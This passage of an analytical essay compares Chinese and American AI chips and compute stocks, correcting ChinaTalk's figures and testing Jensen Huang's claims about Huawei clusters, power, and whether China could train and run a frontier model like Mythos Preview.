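Huawei has since improved memory more than arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the 950DT's memory bandwidth at 4 TB/s, a quarter more than the 910C's, although its processor is a third slower at 8-bit arithmetic. At Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, both chips deliver 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly wants to generate text therefore loses much less by buying Huawei chips than one that wants to train models.

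### The H20

The H20, which ChinaTalk included in its count, is the strongest evidence that a chip with a low H100e score isn't necessarily weak. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's memory bandwidth at 4.0 TB/s, 19% more than the H100's, and its memory capacity at 96 GB, 20% more.

In the roofline example, the H20 stays ahead of the H100 until each chip serves about 44 users. Beyond that, the H20 is limited by its arithmetic speed, while the H100's throughput keeps rising. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported before the launch that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, and its headline names the H20. That lead almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth between the two chips.

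The advantage disappears when a chip processes a prompt, because the chip can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once. Reading a 4,096-token prompt with the 64-billion-parameter model takes about 524 trillion operations. At peak speed, an H100 would need 0.26 seconds, a 910C 0.35 and an H20 1.8. Training is similar, since the chip works on large batches of text. It would take about 6,700 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s.

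These figures undermine ChinaTalk's claim that much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic would be unusable for inference because its memory is too slow. If its 6.5 million weaker chips were all H20s, they would have 26 million TB/s of memory bandwidth in total. Nvidiana's whole stock has about 5.7 million TB/s, counting its newest chips as B200s and its oldest as A100s with 2 TB/s each. About 1.4 million H20s would match that, and China actually bought about 1.5 million.

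Huaweiopolis would therefore be better at generating text for small groups of users, at least with models that fit on a few chips. Most of the weaker chips have more memory bandwidth per H100e than the H100, which has 3.35 TB/s. The 910C has 4.2, the 950DT about 8 and the H20 nearly 27, while the 950PR, with its slower memory, falls slightly below the H100 at 3.2. Among Nvidia's newer chips, the B200 has 3.5 and Rubin has 2.5. Nvidia has increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth, so a country that reaches the same H100e total with older chips usually ends up with more bandwidth.

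ChinaTalk has a better case on response time. A single user whose model runs on one 910C gets at most 50 tokens a second, against 125 on a B200, however many other 910Cs the country owns. To go faster, the operator has to split the model over several chips, and the speed then depends on the links between them. Precision and memory therefore explain less of Huaweiopolis's failure than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk's case against Huaweiopolis rests mostly on the links and on the decision to scatter the best chips.

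### Errors in ChinaTalk's figures

ChinaTalk gives the B200 "roughly 10 petaFLOPs of dense FP8 performance". Nvidia's specifications work out at 4.5 petaFLOP/s per chip for a server with eight B200s, and 5 for the GB200, which runs the same kind of processor a little faster. The figure of 10 is the GB200's dense FP4 speed and also its sparse FP8 speed. "Dense" means that the chip calculates with every number, while "sparse" assumes that half of them are zeros, in a fixed pattern, which the chip can skip. The mistake didn't affect ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute, which uses about 2.5 H100e per B200. That factor matches the GB200's speed, and the standard B200's would be 2.3.

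The comparison with a car's microcontroller contains a larger error. ChinaTalk assumed that a chip's speed halves each time the length of the numbers doubles, so it cut the B200's 10 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits to 2.5 at 32 bits. The rule fails at 32 bits because the circuits that make the B200 fast are built for shorter numbers. Nvidia lists 0.075 petaFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 625 times the microcontroller's speed, not 20,000 times. At that ratio, matching 100,000 B200s would take 62 million microcontrollers rather than two billion, though they would still be useless for training.

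ChinaTalk also gives "the Hopper series" 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but that is the H200's figure. The H100 has 3.35 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, so using the higher number for the whole series makes the 910C look further behind the Hoppers than it is.

The most misleading statement is ChinaTalk's claim that the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training. ChinaTalk's own factors, 0.77 for the 910C and 0.15 for the H20, imply that the 910C does about five times as much arithmetic, which is usually what limits training. Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's and would waste some of the 910C's arithmetic, but ChinaTalk gives no evidence that it wastes four fifths of it. Perhaps ChinaTalk meant the H200, which is about a third faster than the 910C, or inference, where the H20's better memory can put it ahead.

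Most of these errors exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese chips. With the correct figures, a B200 still has three times the 8-bit speed of Huawei's best chip of 2025 and 4.5 times that of the 950.

### What H100e measures well and badly

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defends H100e by arguing that operations per second are the most useful single measure, because AI chips exist to do calculations, and that large developers now widely use 8-bit numbers. The choice of number format usually makes little difference, since most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Epoch AI also calls H100e an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

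The H100e works best for comparing chips on training, processing prompts and serving large groups of users, as long as the chips all calculate at 8 bits and have comparable links and software. It is a poor guide to how quickly a chip generates text, which often depends on memory bandwidth. By ChinaTalk's count, the H20s, 910Bs and 910Cs in China add up to 924,000 H100e, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 2.7 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that the Ascends Huawei can build with Chinese HBM come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output by arithmetic and 1.4% by bandwidth in 2026, and about 1% and 3.2% in 2028.

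Performance in use depends on the job, so replacing H100e with a measure of it wouldn't solve the problem. Nvidia has advertised the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. IFP traced a factor of 2 to comparing 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, a factor of 3.5 to using an H200 system with poor links, and a factor of 2.5 to the GB200's higher price. Dividing 30 by all three leaves the GB200 1.7 times as fast for the same money.

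H100e is a reasonable first measure for judging Huang's claim that China can train a model like Mythos Preview, provided that one developer can link enough of the chips. It probably understates China's capacity to run the million copies that Patel worries about, because so much of the country's chip stock is H20s.

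## Whether more chips and more power can replace better chips

Huang told Patel that if the Chinese wanted more compute, "they just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had already made much the same argument. TechCentral reports that he told the People's Daily there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions, because clusters of Huawei chips could match what rivals offer. How well clustering works depends on how much weaker the chips are, how much time they lose exchanging data, and whether China has enough of them to use its spare power.

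### 7nm chips and Hopper

Huang also said that 7nm chips are "essentially Hopper". This is wrong as a statement about manufacturing, because TSMC makes Hopper chips on a 4nm process. Nvidia's 7nm chip was the older A100, which counts as 0.32 H100e.

The claim is roughly right about the performance of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which has about three quarters of the H100's 8-bit speed. But the 910C needs two dies with a total area of about 1,330 mm² to reach that speed, while the H100 has a single die of 814 mm², so the 910C does a little less than half as much arithmetic per square millimetre. The newer 950 is weaker than the 910C.

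Huang added that developers had largely trained today's models on Hopper. Patel had pointed out earlier in the interview that Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the three best models, were trained on Google's TPUs. Still, plenty of good models were trained on Hoppers, so a chip in that class is powerful enough to be useful.

### Four ways to divide the work

Developers divide a model's work among chips in four main ways, and large runs combine several of them.

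The simplest way to split training across many chips is to divide the data. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. It then computes a gradient, the set of numbers describing how each parameter should change, and the copies average their gradients so that they stay identical. The gradient is about as large as the model, but it crosses the links between chips only once per training step.

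Developers can also divide the model by layer. One group of chips holds the first layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. Only these results cross the links between groups, so the traffic is light. The drawback is idle time, because the last group can't start until the first results reach it. With *p* groups and a batch of text cut into *m* pieces, the idle share is (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1). With eight groups, the chips are idle 47% of the time if the batch is cut into eight pieces and 11% of the time if it is cut into 56.

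Dividing a single layer among several chips is more demanding. Each chip multiplies part of the layer's grid of numbers, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They exchange data at least once in every layer, usually twice, and often stop calculating while they do.

The fourth way suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek's R1 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If the experts sit on different chips, a token's data may have to go to eight chips and back at each layer.

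Zuo and colleagues explain that ordinary clusters work well when the work is split by data or by layer, because the traffic between servers is modest. Splitting individual layers or experts requires frequent communication with very little delay, so many operators keep that work inside one server.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on Nvidia's GB200s. In the training stage for long documents, the developers split single layers 8 ways, experts 128 ways, the stack of layers in two, and each document into 32 parts. Most steps in this stage covered 25,165,824 tokens, or 24 documents of about a million tokens each, so dividing the work by data alone could have kept only 24 groups of chips busy, however many chips the developers had.

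### Why added chips bring falling returns

For a model divided by data, a simple formula gives the time for one training step:

time per step = (6 × P × B) / (N × F) + (2 × G) / L

The first term is compute time, where P is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in the step, N the number of chips and F the FLOP/s that each chip sustains. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The second term is communication time, where G is the size of the gradient in bytes and L is the speed of each chip's link. The factor of 2 appears because, with a common method of averaging gradients, each chip sends about 2G bytes regardless of how many chips take part.

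A small hypothetical model has 5 billion parameters and a 10 GB gradient. Its training uses 4 million tokens per step, chips that each sustain 300 trillion operations a second, and links that each carry 100 GB/s.

| Chips | Compute time | Communication time | Time per step | Share spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 s | 0.2 s | 4.2 s | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 67% |
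| 10,000 | 0.04 s | 0.2 s | 0.24 s | 17% |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes training seven times as fast, and the second only 2.5 times. Using more text in each training step would help, but beyond some point the extra text barely improves the model.

Returns fall as the total speed of the cluster grows, whether its chips are weak or strong. A thousand chips that are three times as fast would take 0.33 seconds per step, the same as 3,000 of the weaker ones, as long as every chip has an equally fast link. Weak chips do worse, though, when several of them have to divide a layer that one strong chip could process alone, because they then have to exchange data.

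Engineers can avoid much of the waiting by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan whose layout leaves more room for this overlap. According to BestHub's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model*, splitting the experts' work into two blocks reduced non-overlapping communication from 25.3% to 8.4%. If those are shares of total training time, each training step became about 18% shorter.

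Breakdowns are harder to work around, and they become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If a chip runs for an average of 50,000 hours before it fails, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure every five hours on average, and a cluster of 50,000 has one every hour. A single failure can stop a training run until the operators restart it from a saved copy.

### Memory speed and link speed

When Patel said that older memory would hold Chinese chips back, Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company". ChinaTalk objects that no network can supply a chip with data as fast as its own memory can. It notes that eight B200s read 64 TB/s from memory but have only 14.4 TB/s of network bandwidth. The network figure counts traffic in both directions, so the one-way bandwidth is 7.2 TB/s, about a ninth of the memory bandwidth.

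ChinaTalk is right about the speeds, but a cluster's links don't need to replace memory, because each chip stores its share of the model in its own memory. Total memory bandwidth therefore grows with every chip added. The links carry only intermediate results, which are tiny by comparison.

In the earlier example of a 64-billion-parameter model, one 910C gave a single user at most 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Suppose the model has 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 16 kilobytes. If eight 910Cs split every layer, each reads its share of the model in 2.5 milliseconds. They also have to exchange those 16 kilobytes twice per layer, or 160 times per token. The total is only 2.6 megabytes, which a fast link carries in about a hundredth of a millisecond.

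The delay in starting each exchange matters much more. If it is 10 microseconds, the 160 exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds, and the user gets about 240 tokens a second, compared with the 125 a single B200 could produce. With eight times as many chips, 64 in all, the reading time drops to 0.3 milliseconds but the delays stay the same, so the speed only roughly doubles, to about 520 tokens a second.

The reply to ChinaTalk therefore works well for moderate numbers of chips but less well for very large numbers, and it depends more on the links having short delays than very high bandwidth.

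ChinaTalk also warns that slow links can make training unstable, because gradients arrive "late or out of step". This risk applies to methods that let chips continue with outdated parameters. In the usual method, every chip waits for all the gradients, so slow links delay training but don't make it unstable.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best test of Huang's idea, because Huawei built it to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

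The 16-bit speeds below come from The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*, and CloudMatrix's memory figures come from a reader's reply to ChinaTalk. The other speeds are per-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips. CloudMatrix's power figure is based on Cunningham's estimate, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026), that 42 of the systems would use about 23 megawatts (MW).

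| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 576 | 360 | 1.6 |
| 4-bit petaFLOP/s | none | 720 | – |
| Memory | 49 TB | about 13 TB | 3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link bandwidth, one way | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Power | 0.55 MW | about 0.13 MW | 4.2 |

Judging by specifications, Huawei did what Huang described. Its machine has five times as many chips as Nvidia's and outperforms it in everything except 4-bit arithmetic and power consumption. It uses about 2.5 times as much energy per 16-bit operation.

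The links between chips also perform well. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. According to Epoch AI, each 910C can send 0.4 TB/s to the rest of the system, while a Blackwell can send 0.9 TB/s inside its rack but only 0.1 TB/s beyond it. A job too big for one Nvidia rack but small enough for a CloudMatrix therefore has links four times as fast on Huawei's machine as it would between Nvidia racks. The 910C also has more link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than a Blackwell has, which weakens ChinaTalk's claim that the network will slow a cluster of weaker chips much more often.

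Zuo and colleagues used the links to spread DeepSeek's R1 across 160 chips, with exactly one expert on each of the 320 dies. DeepSeek's own service generated text on groups of 144 H800s, with three experts on each H800. At best, the 910Cs processed prompts at 6,688 tokens a second per chip. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, at two operations each, so this is about a third of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. When generating text, the 910Cs reached about 10% of that peak. Both results were higher shares of rated speed than those in the team's Nvidia comparisons.

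Prices are harder to compare. The Next Platform guessed that the total cost might not be very different. This seems optimistic, because Huawei's system has five times as many chips and, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, 6,912 optical modules. Nvidia's rack uses copper cables, which are cheaper and fail less often.

Nvidia's newer rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, which Epoch AI expected in the second half of 2026, has about 1,260 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, more than twice as much as CloudMatrix 384. It also has more total memory bandwidth.

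### Training on Ascend chips

Serving a model is easier to spread over weak chips than training one, because many copies can run side by side. But Huawei has also trained large models on its Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes using 8,192 of them to train a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips were 910Bs and reached 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, the run took about 134 days.

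Cunningham reports that Huawei reached the 30% in a later run on roughly 6,000 Ascends, after careful tuning. The run was presumably for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the team simulated different model shapes before choosing one. Their Ascend systems were fast at arithmetic relative to their link and memory bandwidth, so the team favoured wider layers, which give the chips more calculation to do for each byte they move.

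Meituan carried out the largest known training run on Chinese chips, using more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat-2.0, which it released in June 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model fully trained on Chinese-made chips. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that pretraining, the long first stage of training, covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days", and that the engineers never had to return to an earlier saved version.

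Meituan doesn't name the chip, but Cunningham infers it was the 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. He estimates that the run used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as Pangu Ultra, and lasted about 33 days. Meituan had to divide the work in six ways. It also grouped its machines into pods of up to 48 with fast internal links, which it says raised training speed by about 30%. It hasn't published the utilisation it achieved.

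By contrast, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues also attribute a delay in DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei chips. Epoch AI describes Huawei's software as far less mature than Nvidia's and difficult to work with. The R2 failure came before LongCat-2.0, so it doesn't show that such runs are still impossible. But TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

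Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 has about five times the raw arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT, but does the work of about three 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. A developer therefore needs roughly twice as many Ascends for training as the specifications suggest, because of software, communication and breakdowns. These estimates come from a model rather than a test on matching clusters, and the 30% utilisation behind them may improve.

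These estimates may also overstate how well very large clusters perform. Cunningham calculates that a run the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, would take 90 days on 27,000 950DT chips, 49 days on 50,000 or 30 days on 81,000. Each combination comes to about 2.4 million chip-days, so the calculation doesn't account for diminishing returns as clusters grow.

A developer can't simply add whatever chips are available, either. Cunningham notes that chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers use different software, links and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. Developers can still use mixed chips to run experiments and serve users, which leaves the uniform clusters free for the main training run.

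### Huawei's larger systems

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. It has about 4,100 H100e of compute, as much as six or seven Rubin racks, but uses more than 100 times as many chips as one rack. The ChinaTalk reader gives its memory as 1,152 TB, which assumes 144 GB per chip. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to have 96 GB, which would reduce the total to 786 TB.

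The SuperPoD's links are less impressive than their advertised speed suggests. In CloudMatrix 384, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods through a further layer of switches. Each chip can send data into the network at the advertised 1 TB/s, but data for a distant chip may be delayed by a crowded link along the way. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much gets through.

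Mixture-of-experts models with their experts spread over many chips could do well on this design, because they send huge numbers of very small messages. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes. For such messages, the speed at which chips can send and receive them matters more than the bandwidth of any link. A job that regularly moves large amounts of data from one end of the SuperPoD to the other would do much worse.

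### Whether power or chips run out first

Huang is right that a country with plenty of power can tolerate inefficient chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation in China that could help it narrow the gap with the US.

The price of electricity matters less than Huang implies when he says "energy's free." To match one NVL72 at 16-bit precision, an operator needs about 60% of a CloudMatrix 384. That share draws roughly 0.2 MW more than Nvidia's rack, which adds about $140,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, the NVL72's 72 chips would cost about $2.9 million at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a B300. Even an American company could easily afford the extra electricity if it could get a grid connection.

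China's advantage is that it can supply the power, and AI needs very little of it so far. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the computing equipment uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If all 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China used that much, they would need about 4 gigawatts, compared with China's generating capacity of more than 3,000 gigawatts.

Some evidence supports Huang's claim that China has empty data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the district around that site, which would leave nearly a quarter of the racks empty. But an empty building may not be ready for AI, because AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as typical servers and need cooling to match. In one part of Huawei's Horinger campus, the buildings have so little cooling equipment that they probably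 can't hold powerful AI chips.

DeepSeek's plans show that chips are scarcer than power. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. 160,000 Huawei 950DTs would use less than 0.3 gigawatts at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger. McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centres. China could not build them if it were short of power.

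### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's Horinger data centre gives people outside China their clearest view of what the company can assemble in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the rooftop cooling units and work out how much heat they could remove, and so how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 MW. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of the buildings were running.

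Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building's racks with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

That is about 7% (range about 3% to 12%) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The Horinger campus also serves many users, so its chips may never have all worked on the same training run.

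The same figures also partly support Huang. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had 80,000 H100e, so Huawei reached that size with its own chips about two years later. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Horinger is growing more slowly, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a new building for Ascend 950s opens.

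## How much compute a frontier model needs

Horinger is small by American standards, but this weakens Huang's claim only if a frontier model needs more compute than such a site can supply. Huang called the compute behind Mythos Preview "fairly mundane", but neither he nor Anthropic had given a figure at the time. The best public evidence came eight months later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

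*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less", and that the company later clarified that the figure covers all stages of training. Anthropic supports export controls, and a low figure weakens the case for them, so it had no obvious reason to understate the number in this debate.

The figure also fits what Anthropic said earlier. The company told the AI writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though later models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 would cost about $140 million.

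### Whether the figure covers Mythos

Kaplan's statement doesn't establish how much compute Mythos Preview took. It covers only "most" of the models Anthropic "released", and Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June 2026. But even if both models count as releases, the largest and most capable models are the most likely exceptions to a statement about most of them. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on LessWrong, made this point in reply to backslashN. He thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available line, may well have used more than 10^26.

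Outside estimates of Mythos Preview's compute are little more than guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's jump in capability, found no reliable figure and cites a guess of about 10^27 from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He made that guess before Kaplan warned that outsiders had guessed too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and after reading Kaplan he considered a number about a quarter as large. If Greenblatt's guess was too high by the same factor, Mythos Preview took about 2.5 × 10^26. The plausible range is therefore about 10^26 to 10^27, which is wide enough to matter a good deal in judging whether China has enough compute.

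Huang also called the *type* of compute mundane, and he was probably right. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at a single campus in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A Trainium2 does about two thirds as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which makes it slower than Huawei's 910C by specification. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which chips it used for Mythos Preview, but it evidently doesn't need the fastest ones to stay at the frontier.

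### The chips for one run

The number of chips a training run needs follows from a simple formula:

chips = C / (F × U × T)

C is the total number of operations, F the chip's peak FLOP/s, U its utilisation and T the length of the run in seconds. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s for that time. That is about 1% of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count.

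The table varies the assumptions. For the Ascends, it uses the 30% utilisation that Huawei reached after careful tuning.

| Operations | Chip | Utilisation | Days | Chips | Share of China's 2.8 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | H100 | 40% | 100 | 29,000 | 1.0% |
| 10^26 | H100, 8-bit arithmetic | 40% | 100 | 14,500 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 | H100 | 30% | 60 | 64,000 | 2.3% |
| 10^26 | Ascend 910C | 30% | 100 | 49,000 | 1.4% |
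| 10^26 | Ascend 910B | 30% | 100 | 103,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 × 10^26 | H100 | 40% | 100 | 87,000 | 3.1% |
| 10^27 | H100 | 40% | 100 | 289,000 | 10% |
| 10^27 | Ascend 910C | 30% | 100 | 495,000 | 14% |

Huang's claim holds under every assumption here for a model trained with 10^26 operations. Nvidia legally sold China about 116,000 H800s, four times as many chips as the first row requires. Horinger's 910Cs, estimated at 105,000, could finish the training run in about 47 days if Huawei devoted the whole site to it.

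A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take Horinger about 140 days, slow but feasible. A run of 10^27 would take well over a year. Finishing that larger run in 100 days would require three quarters of all the 910Cs that ChinaTalk counted, gathered from many owners and linked together. China would still have enough chips in total, but it would be hard to call them "abundantly available."

These estimates for Ascends may be optimistic. At the pace Cunningham estimates for LongCat-2.0, Meituan's 50,000 chips would need about 330 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

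### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples of how much this can improve a model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

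Anthropic's 10^26 includes reinforcement learning, which needs more chips than its share of the operations suggests. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the time generating text, and in Huawei's tests the 910C reached only about 10% of its peak arithmetic speed when generating text. If a quarter of the operations went into generating text at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the estimate in the first row of the table would rise from 29,000 H100s to about 51,000.

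Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, lists synthetic data among the model's training data but doesn't give the amount. Writing 10 trillion tokens with a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of a 10^26-operation training run. Because generation uses chips less efficiently than training does, it would take about 8% as much chip time as the training run. If the developer kept only one token in ten, ending up with 10 trillion tokens would take about 80% as much.

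A model trained with little compute can also depend on one that took much more. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. If so, a low compute figure for Opus 4.8 leaves out the compute used to train Mythos 5, and a Chinese developer without a similar model to train on would need more compute to get the same result.

### Experiments and failed runs

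Before a large training run, researchers test new designs on small models, measure how the results change with size, and abandon most of what they try. Some large runs also fail. The operation count of the finished model does not include the compute used for any of this.

ChinaTalk estimates that AI training in China requires 298 million H100e-hours a year, including about 50 million for research outside production runs. A single run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Such a run would occupy 1% of the country's chips for 100 days, but it would use nearly a quarter of the estimated annual compute for training and more than the entire amount for research. The estimate is rough, and China could move chips from inference to training.

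### Running the model

Patel worried most about a million copies of a model like Mythos. Huawei's own tests suggest that China could run that many. A 910C running DeepSeek's R1 served 96 users at about 20 tokens a second each, so a million copies of R1 would need about 10,400 chips. If Mythos used ten times as many parameters per token as R1 and ran a tenth as fast on each chip, a million copies would need about 104,000 910Cs, almost exactly the stock Horinger estimated.

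Hacking agents would need more chips than this because they also have to process long files of code, and they would occupy those chips for as long as they ran. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, running a million copies could easily take more hardware than training did, and China would have to take that hardware from paying customers or other projects.

### What the leading laboratories hold

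American developers have far more compute than any one training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch based this estimate on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which OpenAI disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. The $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year implies a similar number.

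Epoch AI is less certain about the others:

- Anthropic probably had more than 1 million H100e. An internal OpenAI memo put its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.
- xAI had 600,000 to 700,000.
- Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's total, which was about 4 million in operation.

Even a large run would have needed only a minority of Anthropic's chips. The 29,000 H100s in the first row of the table are less than 3% of what Anthropic had, and the 289,000 for a run of 10^27 operations are less than 30%. If OpenAI had run all its chips for a year at 40% utilisation, it could have carried out more than 200 runs of 10^26 operations.

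Most of a developer's compute goes to work other than the training run for a frontier model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a developer spends 66% of its compute on research into more capable models. If Anthropic did that with a million H100e, a 100-day run on 29,000 chips would use about 1% of its annual research compute. The run would also be a small part of Anthropic's spending. It would cost $140 million, while Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute bill would double from about $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026.

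ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies, at home and abroad, is therefore about equal to what OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025. That compute has to support ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer, along with recommendation systems and surveillance. A Chinese lab could copy Anthropic's final training run far more easily than the research that led to it.

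Huang's remark that Huawei's "millions" of chips are "way more than Anthropic has" is wrong for 2025, the year he was describing. Huawei made about 805,000 Ascends that year, equivalent to 550,000 H100s, or roughly half of Anthropic's probable stock. He is also wrong if all chips count equally, because Anthropic had about 760,000 Trainium2s (500,000 H100 equivalents) and many other chips elsewhere.

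Huang's claim holds up better when measured against Huawei's output over several years. ChinaTalk counted 1.25 million Ascend chips in total, which may be more chips than Anthropic had, but they provide the compute of only 700,000 H100s. Anthropic has since agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the compute of about 300,000 H100s, or a third of Huawei's expected production for 2026.

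### "50% of the world's AI researchers"

Huang gave no source for this figure, and he used it for several groups. He told Patel that most researchers in "all of these AI labs are Chinese", which seems to include Chinese researchers at American companies. Immediately afterward, he said that China has half of the world's AI researchers. Later he said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, while arguing that Nvidia needs them to write software for its chips.

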